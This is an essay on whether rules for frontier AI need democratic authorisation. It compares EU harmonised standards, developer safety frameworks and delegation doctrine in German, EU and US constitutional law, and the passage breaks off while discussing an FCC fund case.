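# Whether AI standards need democratic authorisation or only a consequential role for elected bodies

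## Who writes the rules for frontier AI and when they bind

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models, and a growing body of rules governs how developers must test, secure, release or withhold them. Any such rule or benchmark is a frontier standard, whoever wrote it. Elected legislatures write few frontier standards in full. The statutes they pass on AI mostly set only general duties, such as managing risk or keeping a system accurate. Others supply the detail, often under a delegation, which is a legislature's grant of power to another body to make or complete rules.

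This arrangement raises an old question in democratic theory. One view is that every binding rule should trace back to a decision by the people, their elected representatives, or someone those representatives authorised. Another is that elected bodies need only a substantial part in governing as a whole, and others may write many of the rules. The dispute is about legitimacy, the moral warrant by which a regime's decisions bind those who live under it.

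Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that such a warrant exists, which is better called perceived legitimacy. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) discusses perceived legitimacy and warns against inferring it from good performance. Social media platforms, for example, gave people easy access to an audience, but the public still came to doubt the platforms' right to set the terms. People may accept a well-liked company's rules even though it has no right to impose them, and they may despise an agency that does have that right. A poll showing trust in AI developers would therefore not establish whether they have a moral right to set the rules.

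Five groups write standards for frontier AI. Legislatures pass laws, such as the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, passed in 2024. Government agencies act under powers given to them by a statute or a minister, as the European Commission's AI Office does when it supervises general-purpose models. Private standards bodies are associations whose committees, with many members from industry, agree technical documents on products as varied as toys and concrete. Officials also appoint experts, including the 60 on the EU's Scientific Panel on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing their models and deciding when extra safeguards or a halt are required.

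### One rule and the choices inside it

A rule on biological weapons might bar a developer from releasing a model that gives novices real help in making a dangerous pathogen until the model's safeguards pass a test. Most legislators could vote for that rule, but nobody could apply it until someone had made several further choices, some of which matter more than the rule's wording.

One choice is how much a model must help novices before its release is stopped. Imagine a trial in which 2 novices in 100 complete the key laboratory steps using a search engine, and 4 in 100 complete them using the model. The model doubles the success rate but raises it by only two percentage points. A threshold of twice the baseline would stop the release, while a threshold of five percentage points above the baseline would allow it. Biology cannot settle which threshold is right, because the answer depends on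 how much danger a society should accept in return for the model's benefits.

The method of measurement is also open. A tester could set written questions, ask specialists to grade the model's advice, or have novices work in a real laboratory with a harmless stand-in organism. The first two methods are cheaper but can mislead, since a model that answers every question correctly may still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Someone also has to define "novice", including whether a chemistry graduate counts as one.

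Whoever sets a standard must also decide how certain testers need to be that a safeguard meets it. For example, a safeguard might pass if fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to extract dangerous help get through. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, testers who made *n* independent attempts would see no failures with probability 0.999^*n*. They would need 2,995 attempts without a failure to push that probability below 5%, and 4,603 to push it below 1%. The stricter standard of proof therefore requires 1,608 more attempts, and whoever sets it decides who bears that burden. These figures also depend on testers trying the same tricks as real attackers, which no one can know in advance.

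Finally, the power to grant exceptions can make a rule tolerable or leave it with no effect. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want the model without its safeguards. A developer may want to use the model internally while the test is still running, and someone must then decide whether internal use counts as a release.

All five kinds of author could contribute to this one rule. A legislature might enact the sentence, an agency set the level of help on the advice of appointed experts, a standards committee design the test, and the developer run it and interpret the results.

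### How a text that no legislature wrote gains legal force

A committee's document or a company's framework has legal force only through a link to the law, and some of these links are more binding than others.

A standard binds most strongly when a legislature names it in a statute and orders people to follow it. American states and cities do this with building codes that a private association drafts. The statute can adopt a fixed edition, which legislators could have read before voting, or it can also cover any amendments the drafters make later. The pathogen test in a fixed edition would go out of date within a few model generations, but if the statute covers later amendments, a committee could lower the threshold without any vote in the legislature.

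A presumption of compliance allows more flexibility. The statute imposes a general duty, and anyone who follows a recognised standard is treated as having met that duty unless an authority shows otherwise. People can meet the duty in other ways, but they must prove that those ways work.

A legislature can also require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's did in 2025. The company decides what terms such as "real help" mean, and the state penalises it if it doesn't follow its own framework.

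Industry standards also enter the law through negligence claims, in which people seek compensation for harm caused by someone's failure to take reasonable care. A court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and industry standards are relevant evidence but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radio receivers to pick up the forecast. Few tug owners had fitted receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade may fall short of reasonable care.

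A contract can make a standard binding even if no legislature or regulator has adopted it. A hospital that buys an AI system can write a standard into the purchase agreement, and the seller then has a legal duty to the hospital to meet it. People outside the agreement usually cannot enforce it, so contracts do little to protect against pathogens made with AI's help, whose victims would mostly be outsiders.

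### The European route

The European Union relies mainly on the presumption of compliance. As Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act borrows its design from EU product safety law. Legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical means to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

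The process starts when the Commission requests standards from one or more of three private bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring or border control and AI safety components in regulated products, the request covered ten subjects. Expert committees draft and approve the standards. The Commission then publishes each standard's number and title in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to the standard counts as meeting the Act's requirements as far as the standard covers them.

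A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a system or model on the market, does not have to use the standard and may prove compliance by other means. Gornet and Maxwell regard this freedom as largely theoretical, since the presumption reverses the burden of proof and lets some providers do without an outside assessor. The standards also constrain governments. Ebers pointed out in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, that member states must admit any high-risk system that conforms to the harmonised standards. Ebers added that the European Parliament and the member states may object to a standard but have no binding veto.

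Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or neglect fundamental rights. It may do so only if no published standard covers the same requirements and none is likely to within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the text, and providers that follow it get the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal its specifications once it publishes the reference of a harmonised standard on the same requirements, so the privately drafted text replaces the one public officials wrote.

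The leading case on the legal status of harmonised standards began with a youth centre in Dublin. Irish Asphalt had supplied stone infill for the building, the infill swelled, and the repairs cost €1.55 million, as the law firm William Fry recounts in *Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on pyrite case*. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard, which implemented a European harmonised one (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court whether EU judges could interpret the European standard, given that a private body had written it.

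In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the harmonised standard at issue formed part of EU law. It relied on the public control over the standard: a directive fixed the essential requirements, the Commission initiated and monitored the drafting, and the standard took legal effect only once the Commission published its reference. According to EU Law Radar's summary, the builder still had to win its case under Irish law, because national law alone decides whether such a standard supplies an implied term in a private contract.

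Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, sees it as a way for European courts to become much more involved in standardisation. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) limits it to one procedural point, the Court's power to answer questions from national judges. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, records the complaint that harmonised standards are private texts with a status similar to law, yet no democratic debate precedes them and the Official Journal does not publish their content.

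The Court dealt with the secrecy half of that complaint in *Public.Resource.Org*. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Standards bodies sell such documents, and the Commission refused in order to protect their commercial interests. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard. The case arose from a request for documents rather than a question from a national court, which makes the narrow reading of *James Elliott* hard to sustain.

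Citizens thus have a right to see these standards, and judges can interpret them. It is less clear whether a court would annul a standard for its content. Ebers thought it unlikely, because only the Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference is an act of an EU institution. Ho-Dac replies in effect that EU judges have already heard challenges arising from formal objections to standards. The judges did not consider in either landmark case whether a private body should have been writing the text.

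### Where the European standards stand in late 2026

Most of the standards for the AI Act do not yet exist. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline current to 21 October 2026. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first published reference to one of these standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. That article covers a provider's internal procedures, so complying with it does not show that a particular system is accurate.

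Legislators responded to the delay by moving the Act's dates. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission had first proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to its own finding that standards or other support were available, with a final cut-off date. The European Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Under their amending regulation of 8 July 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the postponement to late standards, late common specifications and national authorities that were not ready. Elected bodies thus kept control of the dates, but a large part of their reason for postponing them was delay by committees that have no power to amend a statute.

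Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, concludes that Brussels only gained time. The delay also has lasting effects. Under the amended Article 111, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. In Soares's (2026) *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of a hiring tool that reaches the market before December 2027 and stays outside the Act indefinitely. She was speaking before the final vote, and the adopted text allows what she was worried about.

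The gap is wider for frontier models. Article 40 covers general-purpose models, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice. Following the code can help providers demonstrate compliance, but it creates no presumption of conformity, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by implementing act. Much of the code also depends on documents that the providers write. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how a provider must decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks each systemic risk, and must record this allocation in its own safety framework. In the EU today, the pathogen rule would therefore consist of a broad statutory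 duty to reduce large-scale risks, a code that creates no presumption of conformity, and a threshold that the developer chose.

The EU is slowly reforming how standards are written. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time to write a European standard from about six years to four, let companies use interim drafts as proof of conformity, and codify public access after the Court's rulings (Prompt Media, *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani*, 2026). Parliament and Council have yet to consider the proposal. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission specifically on openness in drafting the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

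### What fills the gap

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that while official standards are missing, providers' own documents come to define what the law requires in practice. The law imposes a general requirement, but the body that should specify it has not done so. Providers still have to document compliance, so they decide for themselves what counts as an adequate test or an acceptable error rate. When someone later suffers harm, the court or regulator looks for a measure of what the law required, and the provider's documents are the only detailed one available.

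The article imagines a government agency that uses AI to screen for benefit fraud, with no standard for an acceptable rate of false alarms. It recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families; a published error limit might have forced an earlier correction. In American employment law, federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to show that a hiring test is fair, but they were written for paper-and-pencil tests, and companies with AI hiring tools now fill the gaps themselves. Canada's proposed AI statute left its central terms to later regulations, and critics objected that they could not judge a law whose content did not yet exist. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so Just Security oversimplifies when it credits that criticism with killing the bill.

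Judges and regulators can read a provider's document and reject it, as Just Security concedes. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a court rejected the practice of an entire industry. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those on biological risk. For AI systems under its direct supervision, the Omnibus lets it inspect premises, order access to a system, bring in outside auditors, reject a company's proposed commitments and impose fines. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

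The reply is right that, legally, no provider can make its own reading of a statute authoritative by writing it down, but it describes daily practice less well. To reject a developer's threshold for "real help", an official needs a reason to prefer another, and without a public standard the official has to construct one while knowing less about the model than the developer does. Rejection also tends to come late, when the model is already in use. For a pathogen, the first court case would follow the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent. Other developers learn from one rejection only that a particular document failed, and they may have to guess what would have passed.

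The Omnibus also weakens one of Just Security's examples. The article, written when the postponement was still a proposal, describes providers of high-risk systems as already working out what compliance requires. Their legal duty to certify now starts in December 2027 at the earliest, so these providers are still mostly preparing for a handover. The argument fits frontier models better, because their developers' duties already apply and nobody has yet commissioned an official standard. How much say these developers keep over the rules depends on how often the AI Office overrules them, and four months of enforcement is too short a record to tell.

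## Two claims about what democracy requires of law

In the dispute over who may write the rules, one side wants every rule to be traceable to the people, and the other asks only that elected bodies have a substantial part in governing. Kyritsis states both principles exactly in *Legitimacy and the Misguided Quest for a Representative Constitutional Court*.

The chapter by Dimitrios Kyritsis, of Essex Law School, is about courts and does not discuss AI. It is a response to Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist who defends courts' power to overturn statutes by arguing that courts, too, represent the people. Applying the two principles to AI standards therefore extends the chapter beyond its subject, and parts of its wording fit judges better than companies and committees.

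The weaker principle, the democratic thesis, holds that elected bodies, "primarily, the national legislature", should have "a consequential role in government", and that other state institutions should respect that role. The stronger principle, the unitary legitimation thesis, holds that "at least all the general assignments of legal rights and duties" must be traceable to a decision-making process "with (direct or indirect) popular credentials". A decision has popular credentials when it was made by the people, by those they elected, or by someone those elected authorised. Kyritsis accepts the democratic thesis but rejects the unitary one, arguing that a legitimate state also needs institutions that serve values other than political equality.

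### What has to be traceable, and to what

A legal rule is general when it applies to a class of people or cases. The ban on releasing a model that gives novices real help with a pathogen is general, even if only one company currently has a model strong enough to breach it. An order for that company to withdraw one model by Friday is not general, and neither is a hospital's purchase agreement. The words "at least" in the thesis set a minimum, so a defender could also extend it to individual orders.

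The thesis covers only legal rights and duties, so it excludes a safety framework that a company follows voluntarily. Harmonised standards are a less obvious case. They are also optional, but the presumption of compliance means they change what a whole class of companies and governments may legally do, so a defender of the thesis would want to trace them.

Tracing a rule means following a path back from it to a decision with popular credentials. Elected officials need not have written or even read the rule. For example, a statute might empower an agency to appoint a committee, which then sets the number of test attempts. Kyritsis does not say how many steps the path may have or how specific each grant of power must be, and most practical disputes about delegation concern those two questions.

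The phrase "direct or indirect" makes the thesis's requirement easier to meet. On a natural reading, a referendum has direct credentials, while a statute has indirect ones because representatives voted for it. Indirect credentials can even come through agreements with other countries. *The Democratic Legitimacy of Int'l Human Rights Law* (2009) argues that international courts owe their authority to treaties and so, in democratic countries, to the consent of the people's representatives.

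Kyritsis allows that there is "perhaps" one exception, the common law that judges develop against a background of statutes. Judges build up common law rules case by case, and a legislature can change them. Negligence law is part of the common law in the United States and Britain. A judge who decided what a careful AI developer must do could therefore create a general duty that no elected body had approved.

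This exception creates a problem for defenders of the thesis. If judge-made rules are acceptable because the legislature could override them, so are the rules of a standards committee or a developer, and almost nothing would fail the test. Defenders need another reason for treating judges differently, and the work of the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggests one. In *Representative Lawmaking*, Waldron recalls that the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin called judge-made law "oblique" because a judge's direct purpose is to decide the case at hand. A judge has to give the injured person an answer even when no statute covers the point, whereas a committee drafting a test for AI models could wait for authority. This would not reassure Waldron, who objects that courts make law while officials assure the public that courts only apply it.

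### What the weaker claim asks for

The democratic thesis concerns government as a whole, so nobody can test it on one rule at a time. A legislature may have played no part in setting the pathogen threshold and still have a consequential role, if it decides enough other things that matter. Kyritsis does not set a measure for "consequential", so people can disagree a good deal about whether a particular country meets the thesis.

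The second half of the thesis places a duty on "other state institutions". That suits a chapter about courts, because a court that routinely struck down statutes would leave the legislature with less of a role. AI developers are not state institutions, so the thesis, read literally, puts no duty on a company that lobbies to keep a legislature from acting or withholds the information legislators need. Anyone applying the thesis to frontier AI has to decide whether to extend the duty to powerful private bodies, and would have to argue for that extension independently of Kyritsis.

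Kyritsis rests the thesis on political equality, the principle that no citizen's views should count for more than another's in making binding decisions. Kyritsis notes that other foundations are possible, but chooses this one partly because it supports the strongest case against unelected judges, and partly because it does not depend on whether democracy produces better policies in a given place.

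### Bellamy's "people's law"

Kyritsis sums up the unitary legitimation thesis as the demand that all law be "people's law", a phrase from the political theorist Richard Bellamy's *The democratic legitimacy of international Human Rights conventions* (2014). Some British politicians and judges wanted to leave the European Convention on Human Rights because they thought domestic institutions had a better democratic claim to decide questions of rights than a court in Strasbourg. Bellamy thought the complaint defensible but argued that the Convention could meet it. On his account, an association of democratic states legislates for the Convention and controls it. Those states authorise the Strasbourg court, hold it accountable and confine it to weak review, which leaves final decisions to legislatures. In *Republicanism, Political Constitutionalism and International Human Rights Conventions*,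 he rejects global democracy as impractical and illegitimate.

Bellamy had given a talk on the same subject two years earlier. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The democratic legitimacy of human rights* (2012), he said that the Convention truly has legitimacy only because of the domestic legislation that enacts it. The blog's writer asked what would happen if Parliament repealed the Human Rights Act, which enacts the Convention in Britain. A defender of tracing could answer that the Convention's rules would lose their democratic legitimacy in Britain along with the statute, or that they would keep it through the treaty, to which elected governments agreed. Kyritsis's wording of the thesis leaves open which path counts when a rule has more than one.

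The idea is much older than the phrase, and *Before the Law* finds it in the theories behind the eighteenth-century French and American constitutions. Those theories implied that every law claiming general validity must be attributable to choices that citizens made together. In *Democracy as Public Law*, Bellamy concludes that law is truly public only to the extent that members of the public give it to themselves, and he describes courts as servants who administer law that ultimately comes from the public.

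Bellamy also expects the public to stay in charge of its law, which is more than Kyritsis's formula requires. The difference matters when a constitution is old. Kyritsis mentions, and sets aside, the suggestion that a constitution the people once ratified might "easily" satisfy the unitary thesis for whatever a court does under it. Bellamy denies that an old referendum can give court judgments a democratic basis, arguing that the judges who interpret the constitution today are isolated from the views of today's citizens. If the suggestion were right, it would be easy to trace AI standards to a democratic decision too, because any agency rule the constitution permits would count as authorised by a vote that may have taken place before computers existed.

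### Demands that are easy to confuse with these

Bellamy defends majority rule as a fair way to settle disagreements because it gives each person an equal voice, but neither thesis requires a majority vote on every question. American treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty that the other 66 support. A treaty that passes still has popular credentials. Neither thesis favours referendums over parliaments, either. Waldron argues that representation is the better democratic option for legislation, partly because laws should address people under general descriptions, and a representative likewise stands for a district or party rather than for each voter's personal will.

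Public consultation can improve a rule without authorising it. If an agency receives 10,000 comments on a draft pathogen test, the commenters have advised the agency but haven't decided anything, so the agency's power must come from elsewhere. A parliament can also pass a statute overnight without consulting anyone, and the statute will still have democratic authority.

Europeans can now demand to read the harmonised standards that affect them, but this transparency does not give them a say in those standards. Waldron also distinguishes openness about what an institution is for from openness about how it works. Legislators may strike their deals in private, yet everyone knows that the deals are about making law. A standards committee could publish the minutes of every meeting while the public took it for a purely technical body, even though the thresholds in its documents determined how much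 danger people must accept.

Good results do not give a rule popular credentials either. If a self-appointed group of excellent biologists chose the best possible threshold for the pathogen rule, and a court enforced it as law without any statute behind it, the rule could save many lives and still fail the tracing test. A foolish threshold chosen by an elected legislature would pass. Public trust in the biologists would not change this, because it is only evidence of perceived legitimacy. Someone who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe may conclude that both theses matter less than the quality of the rules, which is a serious position but a different one from either thesis.

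### Why neither claim entails the other

Kyritsis argues that a person can accept the democratic thesis and reject the unitary one. The reverse is also possible, because a state can satisfy the tracing requirement while its elected bodies do almost nothing. The invented cases in this table cover the four combinations.

| | Every general legal rule traces to a popular decision | Some general legal rules do not |
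|---|---|---|
| Elected bodies have a consequential role | Parliament decides how much help with a pathogen is too much, authorises an agency to design the test, and reviews the results every two years. It legislates on other subjects in the same way. | Parliament decides AI licensing, liability and spending. By an old custom that it cannot override, a council of judges who choose their own successors makes the rules of evidence. The council bars evidence from AI systems that fail its reliability test. |
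| Elected bodies have little or no role | Parliament passes one sentence that lets a commission make any rule on anything AI affects, and then stops legislating. The commission rewrites tax, school and employment law. | A military government leaves parliament sitting but takes away its power to legislate. It orders the courts to enforce a safety code that the largest AI developers wrote. |

The commission in the lower left has open-ended authority from an elected parliament. Every rule it makes traces back to parliament in one step, but parliament made only the decision to delegate, and the commission made all the others. Kyritsis's wording of the unitary thesis allows this, although Bellamy would object that the public had lost control of its law. The example works only if that authority is very broad. If parliament had handed over only the rules for frontier models and continued to govern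 everything else, it would still have a consequential role overall, which would satisfy the democratic thesis.

A clearer example of the same point is a country with no elected bodies, where citizens vote by phone on every general rule, including each change to the pathogen threshold, and officials only carry out the results. Citizens would have directly authorised all the law, but the democratic thesis would fail completely because there would be no legislature to play a role.

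In the upper right, the judges' council makes general rules that no voter, representative or statute ever authorised. Because parliament cannot repeal the custom, nobody can treat parliament's silence as consent. Elected bodies still decide most of the large questions about AI and everything else. Under the unitary thesis the evidence rules are illegitimate, however sensible they are, while someone who holds the democratic thesis can accept them and would worry only if bodies like the council took over more of the law or obstructed parliament's decisions.

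### An accord that a president signs alone

Suppose that an elected president and the largest AI developers sign a voluntary accord in which the companies promise to test their models for biological risks before release. The president never puts the accord to the legislature.

As worded, the unitary legitimation thesis does not apply to a purely voluntary accord, because such an accord assigns no legal duties. A company that breaks its promise may face embarrassment but no penalty. If the accord later gains legal force, the answer depends on how. If government departments used statutory purchasing powers to buy AI only from companies that keep to the accord, the requirement would trace to the legislature. If a judge treated the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does, any resulting duty would fall under the possible exception for common law.

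The case is harder if the president orders every developer to comply. The order seems to have popular credentials because voters elected the president, but they did so to an office with limited powers, which the order may exceed. Kyritsis's phrase "a decision-making process" with popular credentials could cover any decision by an elected person or only a decision within that person's powers. The narrower reading is more plausible, since on the wider one an elected mayor could make law for the whole country.

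Even on the narrower reading, a president with the necessary powers would satisfy the thesis as fully as a legislature would. Waldron describes the choice between legislation and presidential decree as one between "two different sets of democratic credentials". He thinks legislatures are attractive for reasons beyond election, since many American states elect their judges and the British House of Lords is largely appointed. One reason is that people know the legislature makes laws, so they know where to take a proposal or an objection. Another is its size. The US Congress has 535 members, and Waldron borrows Aristotle's comparison with a meal, which can be better when many people contribute than when one person provides it.

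A legislature's size matters because its members bring knowledge of how a rule will affect particular places and trades, and Waldron stresses that such knowledge does not reach lawmakers automatically. A president negotiating over pathogens would certainly hear from the developers, but might never hear from the vaccine laboratories that need exceptions. A legislature with hundreds of constituencies might miss them too, but it is more likely to hear from them. These are good reasons to prefer a statute, but they concern how legislatures work. Someone who objects to the president's order on these grounds has moved beyond the unitary thesis, which concerns only whether a rule has popular credentials.

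Under the democratic thesis, one accord makes little difference. Kyritsis's word "primarily" leaves room to count an elected president among the elected bodies, as long as the legislature comes first, and the legislature could pass a statute on the same subject the following week. It would be more troubling if presidents settled AI policy through such accords for years while the legislature voted on nothing important. A president who used an accord as a reason not to enforce an existing AI statute would breach the thesis more directly, by failing to respect a decision the legislature had already made.

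## How a rule is traced to the people in constitutional law

A court that enforces a tracing requirement has to decide how many steps may separate a rule from the voters, which philosophers can leave open. German judges have developed a detailed test, and judges in the EU and the United States apply their own. All of them interpret particular constitutions and treaties, so their rulings cannot settle what democracy morally requires of AI standards. The rulings are still good evidence of how a tracing requirement works when applied to real institutions.

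### The German chain of legitimation

Article 20 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides that all state authority "emanates from the people". Article 79 forbids amending that principle, even by a unanimous parliament. German lawyers took a long time to turn the principle into a working test. Becker, in *The Principle of Democracy*, gives much of the credit to the Federal Constitutional Court and to a famous article by one of its judges, Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde. Under the test, an "unbroken chain of legitimation" must run from the people to whoever makes an official decision.

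The unitary legitimation thesis requires this chain of legitimation for at least general rules. German law goes further and also requires it for individual orders and the internal acts that prepare them. If an agency ordered one company to withdraw a model, both the order and the committee vote that led to it would need a chain.

The chain has two kinds of link. The personal link requires each official to be appointed by someone closer to parliament, up to a minister who answers to parliament directly. The other link, which Becker calls factual, requires officials' power to decide to come from a parliamentary statute or from a regulation made under one. "The people" at the start of the chain means all citizens together, so the people a rule affects most cannot authorise it by themselves.

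A strong strand can partly make up for a weak one. In Becker's example, many officials stand between parliament and the person who decides, but a detailed statute leaves that person little discretion. A junior inspector could therefore apply a statute that bans the release of any model that doubles novices' success with a pathogen. If the statute said only that models must be "safe", the same inspector would be making a large political choice while far removed from parliament. Neither strand can completely replace the other, so a volunteer whom no official appointed could not enforce even a very precise statute.

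### The water boards

This test proved hard to apply in a dispute over two public water boards in North Rhine-Westphalia, the Lippeverband and the Emschergenossenschaft. The boards' compulsory members include the state, local municipalities and private companies that use the water or make the boards' work harder. A 1990 reform let the workforce name representatives to the supervisory boards and the boards of directors, where they held a third of the seats. These bodies exercise public power and can, for example, issue orders about the use of private land.

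On 5 December 2002 the Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement. According to Becker, it reasoned that the strict chain applies mainly to state and municipal administration, and that elsewhere the principle is "open" and "adjustable". It saw self-government by the people concerned as complementing democracy, because both rest on the idea that individuals govern themselves. It also noted that parliament had created the boards by statute. The workers were a minority on the boards, and parliament was entitled to think that their participation would make the boards work better.

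Becker thinks the Court weakened the principle by confusing a political ideal of participation with a constitutional rule about where authority comes from. The boards' members and workers are not "the people", so they cannot authorise anyone to use state power. The founding statute cannot supply the missing personal strand, because it belongs to the factual one.

Becker would have upheld self-governing bodies on the narrower ground that the Basic Law itself allows them, since its framers knew of many such bodies and mentioned them in the text. That argument would not have justified the workers' seats, because worker participation in these bodies was unknown when the framers wrote. An earlier decision had also limited staff participation in state administration. Staff could have a large say over their own working conditions, but only an advisory one over decisions that mainly concerned the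 public task. Becker could not see why the Court let the water boards depart from those limits.

Becker's criticism is convincing, because a later court cannot tell from the word "adjustable" how much adjustment is too much. The decision could also appeal to AI developers, since a legislature might enrol every frontier developer in a self-governing chamber and let the members write the rules. However, Becker notes that members of such bodies may live under their own rules only as long as they do not infringe outsiders' rights. A pathogen threshold mostly determines how much danger outsiders face, so even the generous 2002 reading would not easily cover it.

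### Independent agencies after the Banking Union judgment

The Court later applied the chain to much more powerful institutions. Under the EU's Banking Union, the European Central Bank supervises banks and an independent board handles failing ones. Several German professors argued that their government and parliament should not have taken part in setting it up. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 July 2019* (2019) rejected their complaints. Of the Court's judgments discussed here, it gives the fullest account of how independence affects the chain.

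Paragraph 117 requires that any act of public authority in Germany "can be traced back to its citizens". Paragraph 129 describes the two strands of democratic legitimation again and adds that effectiveness matters more than form. Judges consider the strands together, but every act needs a certain level of democratic legitimation.

The next paragraphs discuss what the Court calls "drops in influence", the points where voters' control over an official weakens. A typical example is a statute that stops ministers from giving an agency instructions. Under paragraph 130, judicial review of the agency's decisions can make up for such a loss, as can oversight rights that let parliament amend or repeal the agency's legal basis and so have "the final say".

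Under paragraph 131, the legislature must not only compensate for the loss but also have a reason for it that the constitution recognises. Even with a good reason, the loss may not undermine the sovereignty of the people. Paragraphs 132 and 133 allow agencies free of ministerial instructions only in exceptional cases. Some tasks have such political significance that the government must remain responsible for them. The Court did not list these tasks and left judges to identify them case by case.

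In paragraph 134, the Bundesverfassungsgericht extended these requirements to EU bodies and gave the central bank as an example of a justified exception. It cited German experience and scientific research to support the view that an independent bank can protect the value of money better than politicians who need short-term approval. On EU law, in paragraphs 135 to 139, the Court found no fundamental objection to independent agencies but called the practice "precarious" for democracy. It also warned that EU bodies reach the limit of what is acceptable when they drift towards being completely cut off from democratic oversight.

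### What EU judges require

The Court of Justice had already considered the German chain in a case about data protection authorities. An EU directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence", but the German states kept those that supervised private companies under government scrutiny. Germany argued that democracy requires officials with power over citizens to take instructions from a government that answers to parliament.

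The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in *Commission v Germany* (2010), holding that democracy permits authorities outside the ordinary hierarchy, provided they obey the law and courts can review them. The court called the absence of any parliamentary influence "inconceivable", but it did not set a demanding minimum. Parliament or the government may appoint the managers, and the legislature may define their powers and require them to report. Such an authority has a personal strand, through the appointment of its managers, and a statutory basis, but no minister can correct its decisions.

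The European Court of Justice also explained why a government might be a poor supervisor of its own regulator. The government might want a company's data for tax collection or policing, be a partner in one of the company's projects, or favour a firm that matters to the local economy. Even the risk of interference could lead the regulator's officials to comply with the government's wishes in advance. Governments that buy AI systems and hope for a successful national AI industry have similar conflicts of interest.

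EU agencies face an additional limit from *Meroni*, a 1950s case. Chamon explains in *Agencification in the United States and Germany* that the original ruling allowed a delegate to take only decisions that followed from "mere accountancy procedures" and objective criteria. Under that ruling, an agency could count how many attempts to defeat a safeguard had succeeded, but could not decide how much help with a pathogen an AI system may give.

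In 2014 the Court of Justice loosened the *Meroni* limit when it rejected the United Kingdom's challenge to an EU agency's powers over short selling. The Court now allows agencies to hold "precisely delineated powers" that judges can review against the legislature's objectives. Chamon concludes that agencies may exercise some policy discretion, although the Court still formally denies this. An EU agency might therefore choose between two pathogen thresholds if legislation narrowly defined the conditions for each. *Meroni* does not restrict the AI Office in the same way, because the Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency.

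### Congress's instructions in American law

American courts examine the statute and the official in separate lines of cases. The cases about the statute correspond roughly to the factual strand. The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and Congress may not pass that power on, but it may let agencies fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", a phrase from a 1928 case. The statute must make clear what general policy the agency should pursue and where its authority ends. Congress has to give more guidance when it grants a power over the whole economy than when it lets an agency define a narrow technical term.

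The latest major test concerned a fund that Congress requires telecommunications companies to pay into. The fund subsidises services for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter, and for early 2022 it chose 25.2% of the relevant revenue. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, objected that Congress had set no maximum.

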